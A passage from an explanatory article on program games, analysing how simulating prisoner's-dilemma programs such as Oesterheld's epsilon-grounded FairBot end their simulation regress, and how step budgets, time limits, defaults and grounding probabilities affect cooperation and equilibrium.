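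Halving the starting allotment to 500 steps removes one level from the chain, so A's run ends with B and B's run ends with A. Each program now plays the other's default, so A defects, B cooperates and the payoffs are swapped, even though neither program has changed. Two programs with the same default, whether cooperation or defection, still both play it, but mismatched defaults are as damaging as before.

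Sharing doesn't prevent stalling either. A partner can do 600 steps of pointless work and then defect. In A's simulation it gets only 495 steps and doesn't finish, so A plays its default. In the real game the partner has 1,000 steps, so it finishes and defects. The delay lets it defect only in the real game without checking whether it is being simulated.

If programs can read how many steps they have left, they don't even need the delay. A program could cooperate whenever it starts with fewer than 1,000 steps and defect when it starts with all 1,000. Hiding the step count prevents this trick, but the delay would still work.

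### Why count steps instead of seconds?

The budgets so far have been limits on the number of steps. BudgetBot's limit is one second of clock time, which is easier to program but makes the outcome harder to predict.

The main difference from step counts is that simulation slows a program but not its clock. Suppose A has a one-second limit and B simulates it. B's overhead reduces the number of steps A completes in that second, but A still times out after one second. B therefore sees A's default as long as B's limit exceeds A's by the set-up time. If set-up takes ten microseconds, limits of 1 second and 1.001 seconds already count as far apart, and the program with the 1-second limit determines both actions. Under step counts with c = 2, one budget had to be about twice the other for this to happen.

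When time limits are nominally equal, tiny delays can decide the outcome. Operating systems do not guarantee that a timer will go off exactly on time, and a delay of a millisecond is a hundred times longer than the set-up in this example. Suppose that A defaults to cooperation and B to defection, both with one-second limits. In A's run, either A's own timer or the simulated B's timer may go off first, and the same uncertainty arises separately in B's run. If either timer is equally likely to go off first in each run, and the two runs are independent, all four outcomes are equally likely and each player averages 2.25. With limits set in steps instead of seconds, the same defaults would give 0 and 5 every time.

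Processor speed can also change what BudgetBot does. Suppose that a partner does 800 million steps of useful computation and then cooperates. A machine that simulates a billion steps a second finishes in 0.8 seconds. A machine half as fast needs 1.6 seconds, which exceeds BudgetBot's time limit, so BudgetBot defects. Other programs running on the fast machine could slow it down just as much, so BudgetBot could act differently in two runs against the same partner, even on the same machine.

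This removes the guarantee that made defaulting to defection safe for a simulator. A simulated partner may answer "cooperate" just within its limit, while the real partner, running a moment later on a busier machine, times out and defects. The simulator has then copied an action that its partner did not take, and its owner gets 0. A partner can also be written to cause this mismatch. Given the match's start time, it can check the clock, infer from a late start that it is being simulated, and cooperate in the simulation while defecting in the real game.

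#### Timers inside timers

When simulations are nested, their timers are nested too, and the timers can interfere with each other. Many programming languages treat a time-out as an exception, a signal that interrupts the current work and travels outwards until some part of the program handles it. If A simulates B and B simulates something else, both A and B have code to handle such an exception.

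When A's timer goes off, the signal should stop everything inside A's simulation and make A play its default. But the signal reaches B's code first. If that code accepts any time-out signal, it treats A's time-out as its own. B then returns its default, which A copies as if it were an ordinary answer. This kind of bug affected a tournament in 2014.

If a simulated program catches a timeout signal meant for another program, the outcome can be reversed. Suppose A defaults to defection and B to cooperation, and A's timer goes off first. A should defect. If B's code catches the signal instead, B's simulation returns "cooperate" and A cooperates, even though B might defect in the real game. To avoid this, each signal needs a label identifying its timer, and inner programs must let other programs' signals pass.

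#### What step counting requires

Counting steps avoids all of these problems as long as the programs use no outside information such as the time. Duclaux and colleagues include simulation in a formal model written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their model gives each run a fixed number of steps, called fuel. If the fuel runs out, the run has no result. Adding fuel can produce a result where there was none, but it can never change a result already produced with less.

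Raising the budget of a simulator with a default can change its action. With A's budget at 1,000, raising B's budget from 1,500 to 10,000 changes B's action from B's default to A's default. Counting steps makes this change predictable from the two programs' texts but doesn't prevent it.

To count steps, the simulator must run its partner through an interpreter that counts them or insert counters into the partner's code, and both raise the overhead factor. The players also need a common definition of a step. If multiplying two numbers counts as one step regardless of their length, a program can do so much work in a few steps that a simulator with a small step limit can still run for hours.

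## How does cooperating with small probability, without simulating, end the regress?

A plain simulator with a budget plays its default only after its partner has used up the steps, so the partner can bring the default about on purpose. Oesterheld's 2018 paper moves the unconditional action to the start. The program may take it by chance before it has run any of the partner's code:

```
grounded_simulator(partner):
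    with probability ε: return cooperate
    action = run partner(grounded_simulator)
    return action
```

This grounded simulator, which Oesterheld calls the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates on each call with a small probability ε, the grounding probability. Otherwise it acts as a plain simulator. Stalling doesn't work against it because it has no budget. It keeps running the staller until the staller defects, and then defects too. But if its partner loops forever, the grounded simulator also loops forever unless it happens to cooperate without simulating.

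### Why the run ends

Suppose both players submit grounded simulators with ε = 0.1. Each call draws a random number between 0 and 1 and grounds if the number is below 0.1. One possible run looks like this:

```
A draws 0.62, so it runs B against A
    B draws 0.35, so it runs A against B
        A draws 0.04, so it returns cooperate
    B copies that and returns cooperate
A copies that and returns cooperate
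```

The nesting depth here is 2. A run reaches depth k only if the first k calls all simulate instead of cooperating immediately, which has probability (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.1, that is 35% for depth 10 and about 0.003% for depth 100. A run never ends only if every call simulates, which has probability zero, so the programs halt with probability 1.

The depth follows a geometric distribution, in which depth k has probability ε(1 − ε)^k. Its mean is (1 − ε)/ε, as Filan points out in the interview with Oesterheld. For ε = 0.1 the mean depth is 9.

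The step-counting argument against two plain simulators relied on the inner run of A taking as many steps as the outer one. With random numbers, the two runs can differ in length. If the outer A draws 0.62 and the inner A draws 0.04, the inner A finishes much sooner.

This works only if each call draws fresh random numbers. Oesterheld's 2022 note models the draw as reading from an endless string of random bits. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates without simulating if its first three bits are all 0. If every simulated program started with the same string, or with the same seed for its random number generator, every level would read the same three bits. The outermost call would then cooperate immediately with probability 1/8, and otherwise the programs would simulate each other without end.

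The two players need not choose the same ε. If A grounds with probability ε_A and B with probability ε_B, a run survives one call to each with probability (1 − ε_A)(1 − ε_B). As long as either ε is above zero, this product is below 1 and repeated multiplication takes it to zero. The mean depth of A's run is

(1 − ε_A)(2 − ε_B) / (1 − (1 − ε_A)(1 − ε_B)),

and swapping the letters gives the mean for B's run. If ε_A is 0.1 and ε_B is 0.01, the means are about 16 and 17. Two programs that both used 0.01 would average 99, so the program that grounds more often does most of the work of ending the run. Even a plain simulator, with ε_B = 0, finishes against a grounded simulator. With ε_A = 0.1, A's run then has a mean depth of 18 and B's a mean of 19.

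### Why both programs cooperate

Two grounded simulators always cooperate with each other, even if each program cooperates unconditionally only one time in ten. Every run ends with a call that cooperates without simulating, and each level above it copies that answer.

The equations for the two actions lead to the same result. Let x be the probability that A cooperates and y the probability that B does:

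- x = ε + (1 − ε)y
- y = ε + (1 − ε)x

Let x and y be the two programs' probabilities of cooperating, and let ε be the probability that a program cooperates without simulating. Each program defects only if it simulates the other and sees a defection, so 1 − x = (1 − ε)(1 − y) and 1 − y = (1 − ε)(1 − x). If either program ever defected, each would have to defect less often than the other, which is impossible. The only solution is therefore x = y = 1, and each player gets exactly 3. The same argument holds if the two programs use different values of ε.

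If ε is zero, both equations become x = y, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent, as they are for plain simulators. Any positive ε removes every solution except mutual cooperation. Grounding therefore both ends the run and determines which consistent answer the programs reach.

The programs cooperate only because their programmers, who prefer a payoff of 3 to 1, wrote "cooperate" in the second line. If both had written "defect" there, the equations would be x = (1 − ε)y and y = (1 − ε)x, whose only solution is x = y = 0. The run would end just as quickly, but each player would get 1.

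If A grounds on cooperation and B on defection, both with ε = 0.1, the result of each run depends on which program grounds first. A's run gives A the first chance to ground, so A cooperates with probability 10/19, or about 53%. B's run gives B the first chance, so B cooperates with probability 9/19, or about 47%. The two real runs use separate random numbers, so their actions often differ. A's owner averages 2.12 and B's owner 2.38. Both would get 3 if B also grounded on cooperation.

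If A still cooperates without simulating with probability 0.1, but B defects without simulating with probability 0.01, the chain of simulations usually ends with A cooperating, and each program cooperates more than 90% of the time.

### How large can ε be?

A pair of grounded simulators is a program equilibrium only if neither player gains by submitting a different program. Suppose player 2 replaces the grounded simulator with another program that halts. This program defects against player 1's program with some probability q. The copy that player 1's program simulates has the same code and input, so it also defects with probability q, though it draws its own random numbers. This assumes that the program cannot detect whether it is being simulated, for example by reading a clock.

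Player 1's program defects if it fails to ground and then sees a defection, which has probability d = (1 − ε)q. Since the two real actions are independent, player 2's average payoff is

3(1 − q)(1 − d) + 5q(1 − d) + qd = 3 − (1 − 3ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

Conforming gives 3. If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the subtracted terms is negative, so no q gives more than 3. If ε is above 1/3, the middle term becomes a gain, and for small enough q that gain is larger than the last term. The pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when both grounding probabilities are at most 1/3 and at least one of them is positive.

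The table gives player 2's average payoff for several values.

| Player 1's ε | Player 2 defects 10% of the time | 50% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.92 | 2.43 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2.99 | 2.83 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 3.01 | 2.95 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

Not every ε up to 1/2 is safe, although a check against a fixed defector alone would suggest so. In the row for 0.4, always defecting lowers player 2's score, but defecting one time in ten raises it slightly. Occasional defection is more tempting because the partner nearly always cooperates, and defecting instead of cooperating gains 2 points against a cooperator. A player who always defects mostly faces defection, against which the gain is only 1 point.

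The bound of 1/3 on ε is specific to these payoffs. If player 2 defects rarely, each defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. Player 1's program copies the defection with probability 1 − ε, which lowers player 2's payoff from 3 to 0. The gain is no larger than the expected loss if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 1/3. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses a prisoner's dilemma that pays only 4 for defecting on a cooperator, so the gain is 1 and the bound rises to 2/3. In that game defecting gains 1 point whatever the partner does, so the incentive to defect is the same whether player 2 defects often or rarely.

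Each player's ε limits only what the *other* player can gain. A plain simulator (ε = 0) leaves the other player the least to gain, and it forms an equilibrium with a grounded simulator. But if both players reason this way and submit plain simulators, neither program returns an action.

Unlike the exact-copy program's equilibrium, this one doesn't depend on how the programs are written. Two players can use different languages, variable names and values of ε without talking beforehand, and their programs still cooperate. The equilibrium is not strict, though, because a player could switch to a program that always cooperates and still get a payoff of 3.

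### What a small ε costs

Against a fixed defector, the grounded simulator cooperates with probability ε and gets 0, and otherwise copies the defection and gets 1. Its owner averages 1 − ε, compared with 1 for the exact-copy program, and the defector's owner averages 1 + 4ε. A smaller ε reduces the simulator's loss but makes the nested simulations go deeper.

| ε | Mean depth of two grounded simulators | 99% of runs stay below depth | Owner's payoff against a fixed defector | Defector's payoff |
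|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 12 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 44 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,603 | 0.999 | 1.004 |

A staller averages 1 + 4ε against the grounded simulator, the same as against a plain simulator that cooperates with probability ε after a time-out. But however small the programmer makes ε, two grounded simulators still get 3 each, which two plain simulators with that random default could not. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long runs as a weakness of the grounded simulator. Adding a time limit would again require a default action for when time runs out.

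Filan finds the repeated calls wasteful, since with a small ε the programs go back and forth for a long time without producing new information. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could avoid these calls. If it detected that both programs were grounded simulators, it could draw the depth from the geometric distribution, start with the grounded action at that depth, and apply the copying rule once per level. Copying leaves the grounded action, cooperation, unchanged, so the compiler could replace the whole computation with "cooperate".

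The shortcut requires recognising the partner's program, but failing to recognise it would be harmless here, unlike with the exact-copy program. A compiler that missed the pattern would run the simulations in full, and the programs would still cooperate.

### A repeated game inside one decision

Oesterheld relates the grounded simulator to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In the program game, each player acts only once, so simulating the other player takes the place of looking at an earlier round.

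In the run traced above, the innermost call to A cooperated without simulating, as tit for tat does in round one. B's simulated call copied that move in round two, and the real A copied B in round three. Grounding corresponds to playing the first round, and simulating corresponds to looking at the previous round. Only the last action counts toward the payoffs. Since each call grounds with probability ε, the number of rounds is random, as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after every round.

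The payoffs also match. Suppose tit for tat plays such a repeated game against a partner who defects in each round with probability q. With probability ε, the last round is also the first, and tit for tat cooperates in it. Otherwise it copies the partner's previous move, which was a defection with probability q. The grounded simulator cooperates and defects with the same probabilities, so the average payoffs in the last round equal those in the program game.

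Totals over all rounds are larger than the payoffs in the program game by a factor of 1/ε, the average number of rounds. With ε = 0.1, a fixed defector plays ten rounds against tit for tat on average. It gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 14, while tit for tat gets 9. Multiplying by 0.1 gives the program game payoffs of 1.4 and 0.9. Cooper and colleagues prove a relation with the same factor ε for a later family of programs that share a sequence of random numbers.

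The bound on ε has a counterpart in the repeated game. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 instead of 3 in one round and 0 instead of 3 in the next. The next round takes place with probability 1 − ε, so the defection doesn't raise the player's expected payoff if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which again means that ε is at most 1/3. If ε is larger, the repeated game is too likely to end before tit for tat retaliates, which corresponds to the program simulating its partner too rarely in the program game.

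#### Turning other strategies into programs

Tit for tat is only one case of a general construction, and it works for other two-player games as well. A strategy that reacts only to the other player's last move consists of an opening move and a rule for responding. Oesterheld turns both into a program:

```
grounded_strategy(partner):
    with probability ε: return the opening move
    action = run partner(grounded_strategy)
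    return the response to action
```

Oesterheld proved in a 2018 paper that such programs inherit properties of the strategies behind them. One such property, he explains to Filan, is exploitability, meaning how much more the other player can get than the strategy's user. Tit for tat is slightly exploitable because it can lose the first round to a defector. In the example above, it loses 5 points over the whole repeated game, and the grounded simulator loses 0.5 on average in its single game. These losses are equal once they are put on the same scale. A programmer can therefore use what economists and tournament organisers have learned about a repeated game instead of studying the program game from scratch.

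Oesterheld mentions strategies that are always slightly more cooperative than the partner's last move. Suppose players can contribute any whole amount from 0 to 10, and both submit programs that open with 0 and answer each amount with the next one up. A run that stops at depth 4 then contributes 4, and any run that reaches depth 10 contributes the full amount. With ε = 0.01, about 90% of runs reach depth 10. A small ε gives cooperation time to build up, as a long repeated game does.

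A program that responds only to its partner's last move cannot use some familiar strategies. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, depends on the whole history, and "win-stay, lose-switch" depends on the program's own last move as well as its partner's. Either strategy would require more than one simulation per call, so the number of running simulations could grow faster than grounding ends them.

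### Should it cooperate with a fixed cooperator?

Like the plain simulator, the grounded simulator gives up 2 points by cooperating with a fixed cooperator. Filan calls this "pretty sad" and gives two reasons to care about it. First, most things a program might meet aren't strategic, and a program that treats a water bottle as a partner worth rewarding is mistaken about what it has met. Second, when people play these games for small prizes, some submit naive programs that a better program could exploit.

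Oesterheld replies that the loss may be smaller than it looks, because a fixed cooperator written by someone who understands the game could be part of a test. Suppose player 1 picks one program at random from this list:

- Program 0 always cooperates.
- Program 1 runs its partner against program 0 and copies the action it sees.
- Program 2 runs its partner against program 1 and copies that action, and so on up the list.

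None of these programs causes a regress, because each one simulates its partner only against a program lower on the list. A partner that defects against program 0 gains 2 points if player 1 picked program 0. But if player 1 picked program 1, that program detects the defection in its simulation and defects, so a partner that cooperates with program 1 gets 0 instead of 3.

Suppose player 1 picks program k with probability ε(1 − ε)^k, the same distribution as the depths earlier. Defecting against program 0 alone then gains 2ε and loses 3ε(1 − ε) on average, so it yields a net gain only if ε is above 1/3. This is the same bound as for the grounded simulator, because the list is a grounded simulator in which the player who submits the program makes the random draw, instead of the program itself.

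The weight this reply deserves depends on who wrote the other programs. By the same arithmetic, a program gains by defecting against programs that always cooperate whenever they are more than one and a half times as common as programs that check for such defection. Oesterheld grants that they probably are that common in a tournament, guessing that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful and that very few run elaborate tests. A player who wants to win should then look for chances to exploit them. Oesterheld would be more careful against people who have published on program games. Repeated games support this caution by analogy, since tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators and people still consider it sensible against a strategic opponent.

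Even a player who wants to exploit fixed cooperators has trouble identifying them. The player can easily add a line that defects if the partner's code never reads its input, but Oesterheld considers this a trick, and a programmer can defeat it by adding a pointless read. The player wants to know whether the partner would still cooperate if the player's own program defected. In a repeated game, the player can test this by defecting in round 20 and watching what happens. But a program in a one-shot game acts only once, and simulating the partner against a fixed defector only shows how the partner treats a different program.

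Oesterheld thinks the question is clearer in games where programs can run each other's code but can't read it. In these games, a simulator can replace every call its partner makes to it with a chosen action and see whether the partner's action changes. This test identifies a fixed cooperator, but such games rule out other kinds of programs that depend on inspecting or comparing code.

### Where the idea came from

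The paper appeared online in November 2018 and in the 2019 volume of *Theory and Decision*, so later works give either year. The same program had been described by 2013, when a participant in an online discussion of a tournament for programs that read each other's code proposed MimicBot, which answers at random intervals without looking at its opponent and otherwise mirrors it. The participant noted that MimicBot's code contains no reference to defection, which might make it easier for other programs to prove that it won't defect first.

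Jessica Taylor later described a similar program, NicerBot, in a comment on a forum post. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. NicerBot never has to run its opponent because it gets that probability from a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Oesterheld's paper cites Taylor's comment and a private conversation with Abram Demski. The paper's own contribution was the link to repeated games and the accompanying proofs.

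*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post about research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes NicerBot slightly differently, as cooperating with a probability ε *greater* than its opponent's. Two such programs also end up always cooperating, because each would otherwise have to cooperate more than the other. But adding ε has a different effect from grounding with probability ε. If an opponent defects 10% of the time and ε is 0.1, the added ε cancels the defection, so the program always cooperates and the opponent averages 3.2. Under Taylor's rule, the program would defect 9% of the time and the opponent would average 2.92. The additive version therefore rewards small defections at every positive ε and is never in equilibrium with itself, while Taylor's rule and the grounded simulator copy even a rare defection most of the time.

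## What happens when grounded programs have unequal budgets?

Two grounded simulators finish with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough. With ε = 0.01, about one run in 23,000 is still going after 1,000 nested calls. A program that has to answer by a deadline therefore needs a budget and a default as well as a grounding probability:

```
limited_grounded_simulator(partner):
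    with probability ε: return cooperate
    run partner(limited_grounded_simulator) for at most b steps
    if the run returned an action: return that action
    return d
```

The calculations below follow from this code and the usual payoffs, and they are not published results. K is the number of nested calls a program's budget covers, including the program's own call. The program times out if all K calls simulate instead of grounding, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^K. Both programs default to defection unless stated otherwise.

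### The smaller budget governs both programs

When both programs have ε = 0.01 and K = 1,000, each times out in about 4 runs out of 100,000, and the players lose almost nothing. If A keeps its budget of 1,000 calls but B has only 50, B times out when its first 50 calls all simulate, which happens 60.5% of the time.

A's larger budget doesn't help, because the B that A simulates also has a budget of 50 calls. When that simulated B times out, it returns "defect", and A copies the answer with most of its own budget unused. A gets only one more chance to ground than B does, at the start, so it defects 59.9% of the time.

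The table keeps A's budget at 1,000 calls and varies B's.

| B's budget in calls | A defects | B defects | Both cooperate | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 99.99% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 200 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 50 | 59.9% | 60.5% | 15.8% | 2.02 | 2.05 |

Both programs cooperate only 16% of the time in the last row because their draws are independent, so a long run for B doesn't make a long run for A more likely. In 48% of matches, one program cooperates and the other defects, so one owner gets 5 and the other 0. Two plain simulators with budgets this far apart would have chosen the same action. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says more generally that without shared random numbers, the exchange inside one program's simulation is "complete fiction". The other program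 may have simulated a different exchange.

A's owner can solve most of the problem by raising A's grounding probability, but not by raising A's budget. The run ends when either program grounds, and half of the 50 calls that B's budget covers are calls to A. If A grounds with probability 0.1 and B still with 0.01, B times out with probability (0.9 × 0.99)^25, or about 5.6%. A's owner then averages 2.93 instead of 2.02, but A does worse against a fixed defector, averaging 0.90 instead of 0.99.

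### Choosing ε for a deadline

Two programs with ε = 0.01 need budgets of 688 calls to keep time-outs to 0.1% of runs, while two with ε = 0.1 need only 66. But the larger ε also raises the average score of fixed defectors and stallers against these programs from 1.04 to 1.40.

The best value of ε depends on how common such partners are. Suppose one partner in ten is a fixed defector and the others are copies of the player's own program. With budgets of 1,000 calls, the best ε is about 0.009, and the player loses about 0.001 points per match. With budgets of 50 calls, the best ε is about 0.12, and the loss is about 0.014 points.

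A player who kept ε at 0.01 with the smaller budget would lose almost 0.9 points per match. The opposite mistake, using 0.12 with a budget of 1,000, loses only 0.012 points. So a player who doesn't know the partner's budget should choose ε as if that budget were small, as long as ε stays at or below the bound of 1/3.

### BudgetBot's one second

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* claims that BudgetBot, the plain simulator that defects after one second, times out against the grounded simulator "as readily as" against the code-reading inspector. The claim depends heavily on how long each call takes, but the post gives no running times.

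BudgetBot never grounds, so when it plays a grounded simulator, only every second call can end the run. Suppose the grounded simulator uses ε = 0.01 and has no time limit. If each call takes a millisecond, one second covers about 1,000 calls, of which 500 can ground, and BudgetBot times out in 0.7% of runs. It times out in 60% of runs at 10 milliseconds per call and in 95% at 100 milliseconds. An ordinary function call takes far less than a millisecond, so BudgetBot would hardly ever run out of time with programs as short as those in the post, but it often would if each call involved a long computation.

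These time-outs also affect the grounded simulator. In its own run it simulates BudgetBot, and when the simulated copy times out and defects, the simulator defects too. At 10 milliseconds per call, the two programs therefore choose different actions in nearly half of their matches, although neither would initiate defection if it had enough time.

The post's broader lesson is that any program with limited resources can fail to reach a conclusion about its partner, whatever method it uses. A player that knows its partner is well disposed therefore still needs the partner to be able to determine, within its own budget, that the player's program will cooperate.

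### Why a larger budget adds so little depth

A budget of 688 calls sounds modest, but the number of steps it takes depends on the overhead factor c. Suppose that every call does 10 steps of work of its own. The innermost simulated call then takes 10 steps, the one around it takes 10 + 10c, and the next takes 10 + 10c + 10c². Simulating m nested calls takes

10 × (1 + c + c² + … + c^(m−1)) steps.

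The running time grows in proportion to the depth if c is 1, and geometrically if c is larger. The table gives the budget each program needs to keep time-outs to 0.1%. The program's own call is one of the K calls, so m is K − 1.

| ε | K | Steps if c = 1 | Steps if c = 1.1 | Steps if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 18 | 170 | 405 | 1.3 million |
| 0.1 | 66 | 650 | 49,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 688 | 6,870 | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 6.4 × 10²⁰⁷ |

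With c = 2, a machine that runs a billion steps a second would need almost 12,000 years if ε = 0.1, but about a millisecond if ε = 1/3. Overhead is therefore a reason to set the grounding probability close to the largest value that still deters defection.

By the same formula, K grows only with the logarithm of the budget. With c = 2, a budget of 1,000 steps covers 7 calls, a million steps cover 17 and a billion cover 27. At ε = 0.1, the corresponding time-out rates are 48%, 17% and 6%.

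The same growth affects grounded simulators that have no budget at all. Each further level is reached with probability 1 − ε times that of the level before, but costs c times as much. The average number of steps is therefore

10 × (1 + c(1 − ε) + c²(1 − ε)² + …),

which is 10 / (1 − c(1 − ε)) if c(1 − ε) is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With the payoffs used here, two grounded simulators are in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3, so their average running time can be finite only if c is below 1.5. With ε = 0.01, c has to be below about 1.0101.

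A typical run can be short even when the average is infinite. With c = 2 and ε = 1/3, more than half of all runs finish within 30 steps and 96% within 2,550. Rare, enormous runs make the average infinite, and these are the runs that a budget cuts off. Filan's estimate that two grounded simulators need about 1/ε rounds is still correct, but it counts rounds, not steps.

A programmer can keep c close to 1 by calling the partner as an ordinary function instead of running it through an interpreter that counts steps. The budget then has to be a limit on clock time, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

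### Which default works best?

Suppose two limited grounded simulators have equal budgets, default to defection, and each time out with probability t. Each owner then averages 3 − t − t². Either owner could get 3 by switching to a program that always cooperates, because it finishes long before the partner's budget runs out. The pair is therefore not quite a program equilibrium.

It can still be very close to an equilibrium, however. As long as ε is at most 1/3, no program averages more than 3 against a limited grounded simulator that defaults to defection. Stalling doesn't help, because the simulator treats a failure to answer as defection. Switching programs therefore gains at most t + t², which is about 0.00004 points when ε is 0.01 and both budgets cover 1,000 calls. With budgets of 1,000 and 50 calls, though, either player would gain about one point by switching to a fixed cooperator,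 so unequal budgets can undo the near-equilibrium.

Cooperating by default after a timeout removes the mismatch. Every run then ends in cooperation, whether a program grounds or times out, and both owners get 3 at any pair of budgets. But a staller can now get 5 every time, so this default gives up the protection that grounding offered.

#### Cooperating at random after a time-out

A program could also cooperate with some probability q when its time runs out. Against a staller, it then cooperates with total probability

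h = ε + (1 − ε)q,

either by grounding or by its default. A partner that always stalls and defects averages 1 + 4h, which is more than 3 only if h is above one half.

But a partner can do better by stalling only some of the time. Suppose it draws a private random number, stalls and defects with a small probability, and otherwise cooperates at once. The simulator fails to copy a share h of these defections. That share would be ε without a budget, so the earlier bound of 1/3 on ε now applies to h. The programmer can therefore set q to at most about 0.33 when ε = 0.01 and about 0.26 when ε = 0.1.

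For example, if h is one half, a partner that always stalls gets exactly 3 and gains nothing, but one that stalls half the time and otherwise cooperates at once averages 3.125. Cooper and colleagues find the same difficulty in other games. They find that when programs randomise separately, a player can deviate with probability q in a way that the others detect with probability at most q.

A random default within this limit helps a little. With budgets of 1,000 calls for A and 50 for B, ε = 0.01 and q = 0.32, each program defects about 41% of the time instead of 60%. Both cooperate in 35% of matches instead of 16%, and each owner's average payoff is about 2.4. The random default has to be B's, because A reaches its own default only in extremely long runs. A's owner therefore can't get the same improvement by changing A.

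### Drawing the depth instead of running the calls

The clever compiler that Oesterheld describes to Filan draws the nesting depth at random and skips the calls. This would avoid most time-outs, because a run 688 levels deep would take hardly longer than a shallow one, whatever the overhead factor.

Only one player needs such a compiler. If A recognises B as a grounded simulator and immediately answers "cooperate", B's simulation of A also ends early. B then copies that answer, even with a budget of 50 calls, as long as A's recognition step fits within that budget.

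Programs that fail to recognise their partners run the calls in full. Without a deadline, this just takes longer, but with one, the programs time out again. Filan sketches a program that compares its partner's text with known versions of the grounded simulator and simulates only if none matches, but notes that adding a few spaces to the text would make the comparison fail.

A recogniser that worked on every program would hardly be faster than running the partner. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a similar result for checkers that decide whether a program is safe to admit to a computer system. If the question covers only the program's first T steps, a checker can always answer it by running the program for T steps, but no checker can reliably answer much sooner. As in the halting problem, a program can run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of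 what the checker predicts. The checker is therefore wrong about this program whenever it answers early enough for the program to act on the answer within T steps.

A partner in a program game could use the same trick, running A's recogniser on its own code and defecting if the recogniser predicts cooperation. A recogniser could still identify particular designs quickly. Oesterheld's compiler would use some specific shortcuts, as ordinary compilers do, rather than search for proofs about arbitrary programs.

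#### Knowing the depth in advance

The programs designed by Cooper and colleagues determine their depth before they simulate anything. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers, and its depth is how many of them come before the first one below ε. It then runs its partner on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front, so a partner built the same way has a smaller depth.

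This is useful under a deadline because the program determines how deep the run will go before it uses up its budget. Cooper and colleagues don't design their programs for deadlines, but a programmer could add a rule that if the depth exceeds the program's budget, it skips past the number that ended the count and starts counting again. Two such programs always finish and cooperate with each other, even if one has a budget of 1,000 levels and the other only 50. When the program with the larger budget runs its partner at depth 300, the partner skips ahead to a depth within its own budget.

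The rule's drawback is that it sets a maximum depth. Cooper and colleagues prove that if a program deviates only at depth t₀ or more, other programs can observe the deviation only from depth t₀ + 1 or more. If no program goes beyond depth 50, a program can defect at depth 50 without being observed.

With ε = 0.01 and a maximum of 50, a program draws the maximum depth about 1.5% of the time. Defecting each time this happens gains 2 points, or 0.03 on average. A lower maximum increases this incentive to defect. With c = 2 and a budget of 1,000 steps, a program can run only six levels of simulation, and defecting at the last one gains about 0.28 points on average.

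The same plan fails when there is no maximum depth. If a program defects at every depth from t₀ up, its partner detects the defection 1 − ε times as often as it happens, which is enough to deter defection whenever ε is at most 1/3.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, reach a similar result using a different method. They study a device that simulates both players together before they act. The simulated players have the device too, and it refuses each request with a small probability, such as 1%, so the simulations end. They prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. If the device has a limited simulation budget, the set-up is equivalent to a finitely repeated game.

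In a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players have no reason to cooperate in the last possible round. Since they will defect there whatever happened before, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before that either, and so on back to the first round. The same argument applies to simulation depth. If both programs defect at depth 50, a program loses nothing by defecting at depth 49, because its partner would see this only at depth 50, where the partner defects anyway. Players gain very little from each such change when the maximum depth is high, so they may not bother to make it. But among programs that learn about each other only by simulation, a known maximum depth leaves no exact equilibrium in which both always cooperate.

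### Passing on part of the budget

The shared allotment of steps, or "gas", proposed in a comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also looks promising for grounded simulators. A program that has too few steps left to simulate anything can cooperate, as if it had grounded. Every chain of calls then ends in cooperation, so two such programs get 3 each even if their starting allotments differ.

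The program can also defect against a partner that stalls until its budget runs out and returns no answer. This never makes it defect against an honest copy, because a copy that runs low on budget cooperates and so still returns an answer.

Grounding still doesn't protect against a program that can tell from the size of its allotment whether it is being simulated. If player 2's program cooperates when it starts with 495 steps, as in a simulation, and defects when it starts with the full 1,000, the grounded simulator always cooperates and player 2 gets 5 every time.

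Kovarik and colleagues describe the same failure in a simpler version of their game, where the players watch one simulation of themselves before acting and the simulated players watch nothing. Any player who has seen a simulation can conclude that the game is real. Defecting then doesn't affect what the other player does, so both defect. The recursive version avoids this because simulated players also see simulations, so their situation looks just like the real one.

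Hiding the number of remaining steps makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it, because a program can measure how many steps it was given. For example, player 2's program could give half of its remaining steps to a pointless job that takes 200 steps. With an overhead factor of 2, the job finishes if the program started with 1,000 steps. If it started with 495, the job runs out of steps, and the program still has the other half to return "cooperate".

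Making the starting allotment random would be a better remedy. Cooper and colleagues' programs can read their own depth, but they can't use it to determine whether they are being simulated, because a real program may also start at that depth. A game could do the same with steps by drawing each match's allotment from a suitable distribution. A program with 495 steps could then not determine whether the match had started there or a program with 1,000 steps was simulating it. However, any real machine has a largest possible allotment, and a program that receives it can detect that nothing is simulating it.

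## What if a program must run more than one simulation?

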